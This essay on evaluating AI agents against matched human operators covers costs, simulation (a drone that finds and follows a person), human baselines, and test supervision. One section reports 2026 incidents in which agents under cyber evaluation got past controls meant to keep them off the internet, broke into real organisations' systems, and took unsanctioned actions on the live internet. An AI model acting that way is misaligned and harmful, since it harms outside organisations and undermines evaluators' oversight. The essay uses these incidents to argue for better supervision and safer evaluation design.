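Failures can do more damage with a robot than on a screen. While preparing Butter-Bench, the researchers found that models would drive the robot down the stairs. Telling a model it had wheels made it avoid stairs, but it sometimes mistook them for a ramp or drove over the edge while moving closer to photograph them as a warning. In Project Fetch, the team with Claude told its robot dog to walk at one metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser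 grabbed the robot and switched it off before it did any damage.

Someone has to be ready to stop the robot, and this can affect the score. If a supervisor stops 10 of the agent's 100 runs, and 5 of those would have succeeded, counting them as failures lowers the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points. A supervisor who distrusts machines may stop the agent sooner than a human operator doing the same thing. The supervisor shouldn't know who is in control, and the same written rule should apply to both, such as stopping whenever the gripper comes within five centimetres of a person. The evaluator can also report a range of possible success rates. An agent with 50 successes, 40 failures and 10 stopped runs would have succeeded in 50 to 60 per cent of its runs if none had been stopped.

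RoboArena screens new policies before they reach the other laboratories. The organisers check that a policy sends commands in the right format, then run it in several scenes with a specially trained evaluator ready to intervene. Human operators could go through the same trial, which would also give them some practice.

### A simulated office and a real wall

A simulation removes most of these difficulties. It resets exactly, nothing wears out, and an evaluator can run hundreds of copies at once. Operators can also take part by steering the simulated robot using the views from its simulated cameras. But the simulation has to get friction, lighting and many other details right. Atreya and colleagues point out that even simulators built for visual and physical realism sometimes fail to reflect a policy's real-world performance.

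Anthropic's *Project Pilot* (2026) shows the value and limits of simulation. In it, a drone had to find a particular person in an office and follow them, an ability that could help a rescue team or a stalker. Andon Labs divided the task into five parts and simulated each in a benchmark called Drone-Bench. An agent has to build a map from videos of the office, work out where the drone is, fly between rooms, recognise the person from a photo and follow them.

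The agents write the flight programs in advance instead of steering. As a baseline, Andon Labs' staff wrote their own programs with the help of coding agents and showed that these programs could complete the whole mission. A model passes a part of the mission if it does at least as well as the baseline. Andon Labs tested 15 models from three developers. The best, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, passed four of the five parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but its average run passed only three. No model passed the mapping part, where the best result was about 47 per cent of the baseline.

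Whether the best run or the average run matters more depends on whether the failures happen in a simulator or in flight. Someone who wants to misuse the drone could generate ten programs, try them in a simulator and fly only the best, provided the simulator is good enough to identify it. If the agent had to work everything out in the air, each failed attempt might crash the drone.

When Andon Labs let Fable 5 control the real drone, it recognised and followed the person noticeably better than the baseline program. But it couldn't fly between rooms, because errors in its map carried over into its estimate of its position, and it flew into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway. The mission requires all five parts, so passing four in simulation still meant failing the mission.

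Anthropic argues that scoring the five parts of the mission separately prevents surprises. A test of the full mission would show repeated failure and then sudden success, while the five scores show steady progress and the one part that models still can't do. That is a good reason for safety evaluators to keep the separate scores. They are also easier to collect in simulation, because testing 15 models ten times on each part would take 750 real flights.

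In the real flights, the drone flew slowly through one office with few people, and the evaluators did not test it outdoors or in crowds. The baseline also does not show how well a human pilot would do. A trained pilot with a hand controller and the drone's video could probably follow somebody down a corridor without first building a map, as most people could on foot. Having a pilot fly the same drone through the same rooms, with the same camera and delay, would show how far current agents are from the skill that a human stalker or rescuer already has.

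## What the tests cost and when they are worth running

Operators' time is often the largest expense in a matched-operator test, and it grows with the number of attempts and the length of the tasks. For example, testing trained pilots on the Project Pilot drone would show how far the agents are from human skill, but it would mean paying the pilots. Before running a test, an evaluator can estimate its cost and work out whether any likely result would change a decision.

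### A budget in five parts

The main costs are operator hours, judge hours, agent compute, the environment and supervision. As calculated earlier, showing that an agent is within 10 points of people takes about 260 attempts on each side, or 468 human attempts if each operator makes five. If an attempt takes eight hours and operators earn $100 an hour, operator pay comes to $208,000 for 260 attempts and $374,400 for 468.

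Published figures help estimate two of the other costs. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long command-line tasks, estimates that models used $48.40 of computing per task on average. *AgentSynth* (2025) reports that the 175 tasks in TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, took 3,000 hours to build, or about 17.1 hours each. The remaining assumptions in the table are invented.

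| | Basis | 260 human attempts | 468 human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 8 hours per attempt | $208,000 | $374,400 |
| Judges | Two judges spend half an hour each on every attempt | $52,000 | $72,800 |
| Agent compute | 260 runs at $48.40 | $12,600 | $12,600 |
| Environment | 100 tasks at 17.1 hours each | $171,000 | $171,000 |
| Supervision | One person on duty day and night for eight days | $19,200 | $19,200 |
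| Total | | $462,800 | $650,000 |

*All labour costs $100 an hour, and the agent makes 260 attempts in both columns.*

The compute figure is an average over many models, and the strongest ones cost far more. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, GPT-6 Astra cost $838 per solved task. At that price, 182 successes in 260 attempts would cost about $152,500 in compute. Long time limits also raise the cost, since a solution found in the third hour cost about eight times as much as one found in the first.

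The same environment can test several agents, as long as its tasks stay secret. Software can also write the tasks. *AgentSynth* generates them for about ten cents each, but someone still has to check that a person could complete them and that they resemble the job.

### Spending less on operators

An evaluator can reduce the $208,000 in three obvious ways, and each weakens the result.

| Change | Operators' cost | What the evaluator gives up |
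|---|---|---|
| A margin of 15 points instead of 10 | About $92,000 (115 attempts) | An agent that fails 14 more cases in every 100 than people do still counts as equal |
| Two-hour tasks instead of eight-hour ones | $52,000 | Evidence that the agent can keep a full day's work on track |
| One human baseline for five agents | $41,600 per agent | Five separate comparisons, since an error in the baseline affects them all |

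Sharing a baseline is usually the best of these if the agents arrive within a few months of each other. But a success rate of 70 per cent from 260 attempts has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5.6 points either way. If the operators had an unlucky week and their true rate is 75 per cent, all five agents will look five points better relative to the operators than they are, and testing a sixth agent won't correct the error.

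The wider margin is harder to defend if the evaluator picks it only because the budget ran out. A telephone company that can't tolerate 15 extra failures in 100 calls learns little from a test with a margin that wide. It would do better to narrow the claim to one kind of call.

### What studies have paid

Few studies publish what they spent on people, and the amounts vary widely. In *SUPER* (2024), a benchmark of setting up and running code from research projects, experts earned $30 to $40 an hour and normally had up to four hours per task. Their 50 solutions cost $6,580, or about $132 each. At that price, 260 attempts would cost roughly $34,000, although the experts' work was meant to show that the tasks could be done, not to provide a baseline for close comparison.

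*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests biology skills relevant to biosecurity, paid qualified biologists $200 for each task they finished, with a limit of five hours. The evaluators checked screenshots and compared the biologists' answers with AI-generated ones to make sure nobody had used AI. The professionals in the university penetration test earned $2,000 for about ten hours.

For METR's baselines, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts totalling 2,529 hours, which would cost about $253,000 at $100 an hour. Nearly all of those hours went into the longer tasks.

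Preparation adds to the cost. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with experts at designing experiments, recruited 24 researchers and paid each to read about their field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. At $100 an hour, this reading would cost between $9,600 and $38,400 in total.

A large AI company can afford the $650,000 test, but a government body may not be able to. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, the US government's AI testing centre will receive about $10 million in 2026, so one test would use 6.5 per cent of its budget. The British institute has £360 million of government backing and could run several.

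### Tasks that take weeks

As agents take on longer tasks, evaluators need longer tasks to find the agents' limits, and the cost of paying human operators rises in proportion. At $100 an hour, 260 attempts at a 40-hour task cost just over $1 million, and 260 attempts at a month-long task cost more than $4 million. If the tasks in a matched test doubled in length every 143 days, the rate Kwa and colleagues found for models from 2024, the cost of its operators would grow nearly sixfold in a year.

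Testing human operators is slow as well as expensive, and recruiting them is hard. An evaluator can run 260 copies of an agent at once, but few professionals can leave their jobs for a month to take a test, and those who can may not be typical of their profession. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time they finish.

In January 2026, METR increased its number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, but relied on estimated human times for most of them. A month later, METR (2026) described the enlarged set as nearly saturated and said it needed longer tasks. Long tasks also produce worse human data. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* says that METR plays down its figures on how reliably people succeed because its participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. The post argues that even this imperfect data is a better guide to human-level ability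 than a success rate that stays the same however long the task is. That is reasonable for a rough forecast, but researchers running a matched test need to know whether people tried and failed or left before finishing.

*TasteVal* shows one way to reduce the human work. Its experts and the AI systems both hand their experiments to the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, and have the same computing budget and time limit. The experts therefore spend their time choosing and interpreting experiments instead of writing code. This makes the comparison suitable for claims about research judgement, but not about programming.

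### When a baseline expires

A human baseline describes particular people using particular tools, so it can go out of date even if the tasks stay secret. Suppose billing clerks complete 70 per cent of difficult refunds in January, and an agent completes 68 per cent in June. The agent passes if the test allows a 10-point margin and includes enough attempts. But if the company gave its clerks an AI assistant in April and they now complete 80 per cent, the agent is 12 points behind the people it would replace.

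The January baseline still works for a claim about unaided human skill, provided the billing program hasn't changed. But a new unaided baseline is getting harder to collect. METR (2026) began a second experiment on how AI tools affect software developers' speed in August 2025, and found that more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably made its estimate of the speed-up too low. A matched test that bans AI would likewise recruit only operators who are willing to work without it, and they may be better at doing so than their colleagues.

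Evaluators can check an old baseline by having new operators repeat some of the tasks. Forty attempts at eight hours each cost $32,000 but would reliably show only that a baseline is badly out of date, because the 95 per cent interval for the difference from the old 70 per cent extends about 15 points either way. That is too imprecise to renew a baseline for a test with a 10-point margin. Evaluators therefore have good reason to collect a new baseline when the interface, the operators' usual tools or their training changes, without waiting for proof that the old one is out of date.

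### Agents that reached real organisations

Connecting a test to live systems makes it more realistic, because the agent deals with the same websites, software and people as an operator. But it also lets the agent's mistakes affect people who never agreed to take part. This happened in several tests of cyber capabilities in 2026.

In July, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had flagged suspicious activity weeks earlier, on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the evaluation could continue. Supervision therefore has to include a rule for when to stop a test and someone with the authority to stop it.

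Because of a setup mistake, an outside company's test environment had internet access, and Anthropic's Claude models gained access to real computer systems in three cases. Anthropic traced the earliest to April and stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic found the three cases by reviewing more than 141,000 runs, and that two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything. Meta also reported an incident. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at all three companies involved the same testing firm, so one faulty environment can affect several developers at once.

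The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access because human attackers have it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI found that these actions caused no harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 runs come to about one in 47,000, while AISI's rate is about one in 12. Anthropic's figure covers successful access to real systems, mostly from tests that should have been sealed, and AISI's covers attempts in one difficult test with the internet open. AISI's ten runs were also partly connected through files agents had left behind. Neither rate predicts what another test would produce, but together they suggest that tests with open access should have a far larger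 supervision budget than sealed ones.

All three organisations changed their procedures:

- OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes stronger isolation and a pause in some training. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all evaluations where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After a severe alert, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was false.
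- Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to keep cyber evaluations offline by default, check the isolation before each one, state what is off limits and monitor the agents as they work. It has resumed external tests under these rules.
- AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and reviewed its test designs. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that it could resume most of its work.

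Governments have issued similar advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) recommends testing the emergency shutdown and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes American guidance calling for single-use equipment where possible and a strict list of permitted connections.

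Evaluators still disagree about whether to cut tests off from the internet completely. In Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026), Dan Lahav, who runs the testing company Irregular, argues that measuring a model's capabilities requires conditions as close as possible to the real threat. He has a point, since an agent without web access may fail where a real attacker would look something up. But his company's own misconfigured tests show how web access can go wrong.

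A matched-operator test can avoid part of this conflict by giving both sides the same restricted internet. The evaluator could copy the manuals, software and websites that operators normally use onto a sealed network, then have a few professionals try it and report what is missing. The comparison would remain fair because both sides would lose the rest of the web, though scores might be lower than in real life. Both sides should also get the same written limits. Anthropic recommends phrasing these as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because its models had been told they had no access when they did.

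### Deciding how far to go

A full test is worth running only if it could change what somebody does. Suppose a telephone company would lose $3 million by buying an unsuitable agent, and after cheaper tests there is still a 5 per cent chance that the agent it plans to buy is unsuitable. Even a perfect test would save the company only $150,000 on average, far less than the $462,800 budgeted for the full test. If the chance of a mistake were 30 per cent, a perfect test would save $900,000 on average, and a test that caught just over half of the mistakes would cover its cost.

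The evaluator can therefore work up from cheap tests to expensive ones:

1. Run automatic benchmarks with a good harness. Stop if the result is so far from the level that matters that no plausible error would change the decision. A low score on a test of dangerous capabilities counts only after a serious attempt at elicitation.
2. Give the agent realistic tasks through the operators' interface, but without operators, and compare it with a fixed standard or with earlier models. Using 20 tasks, 50 runs and two days of supervision, this costs about $46,400 at the rates above, a tenth of the full test. The success rate is uncertain by at least 13 points either way, which is enough to tell whether it is near the level that matters.
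3. Add human operators when the result is near that level and the decision depends on how the agent compares with people.

OpenAI's safety framework similarly combines automated evaluations that are easy to repeat with deeper expert assessments, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Evaluators who stop at the second step can still report responsibly, since McCaslin and colleagues accept previously released models' scores as a reference point in place of a human baseline.

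Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once an agent comes within 10 points of expert intruders. If the agent breaks into nearly every simulated network at the second step, the developer should add the safeguards without paying for experts, because a human comparison would be very unlikely to change the decision. If the agent succeeds about half the time, experts are worth hiring. At the $200 an hour paid in the university study, 260 eight-hour attempts would cost $416,000. The developer could also skip the test and add the safeguards anyway, which is better when they cost less than the test or when the agent will be released before the experts could finish.

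A full test covers one job, so testing a claim of general ability on ten jobs at $462,800 each would cost over $4.6 million. Looking for failures first is much cheaper. Even if an agent can do 90 per cent of jobs, a random sample of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one it can't do. A few interface-matched tasks from each job should reveal the clearest failures, and one failure is enough to refute a claim that the agent can do any job. Human operators become useful once the search finds no failures and the remaining doubt is whether the agent's work is as good as theirs. If nobody's plans depend on the label "general", the money is better spent on testing the particular jobs that somebody wants done.

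The maker of a household robot can begin in simulation and then move to real kitchens, with fixed standards for broken cups, unfinished chores and unsafe movements. Testing the robot under human teleoperation is worthwhile when the maker has to decide whether to improve the hands or the software, but it doesn't resolve a family's main safety concern, which is injury. If a robot completes 260 chores without hurting anyone, the true injury rate could still be as high as about 1 in 90 chores at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, which nobody would accept at home. The family would learn more from many more hours of supervised operation than from a comparison with 52 operators.

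### Spending the money on elicitation

For tests of dangerous capabilities, there is a good argument for spending money on getting more out of the agent instead of on human operators. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that evaluations establish lower bounds on capability. A better harness can raise that bound, while human operators only help to interpret it.

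The $208,000 for operators could instead pay an engineer to work full-time for a year at $100 an hour, or cover about 4,300 agent runs at $48.40 each. If the agent is failing, the engineer's work is likely to reduce the evaluator's uncertainty more than learning whether people succeed 60 or 70 per cent of the time.

The argument is weaker for a company choosing a help-line agent, because the company will use the harness it buys and needs to know whether the agent performs as well as its staff in that harness. Even in a safety test, elicitation has no natural stopping point, and more effort doesn't always make a test more informative. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations of larger systems introduce more sources of variation into the result. Testers may therefore need many more runs to tell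 an improvement from luck when a harness has several cooperating agents.

Some human attempts are worth paying for in either case, because they show that the tasks can be done. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude it couldn't finish without going beyond the task, and AISI thinks this may have encouraged its misconduct. Anthropic now asks its testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable. Having one professional attempt each of 20 eight-hour tasks would cost $16,000 and expose many broken ones before the agent starts. The evaluator could then spend most of the remaining money on elicitation and hire the other operators only if the agent's best result comes close to the threshold.
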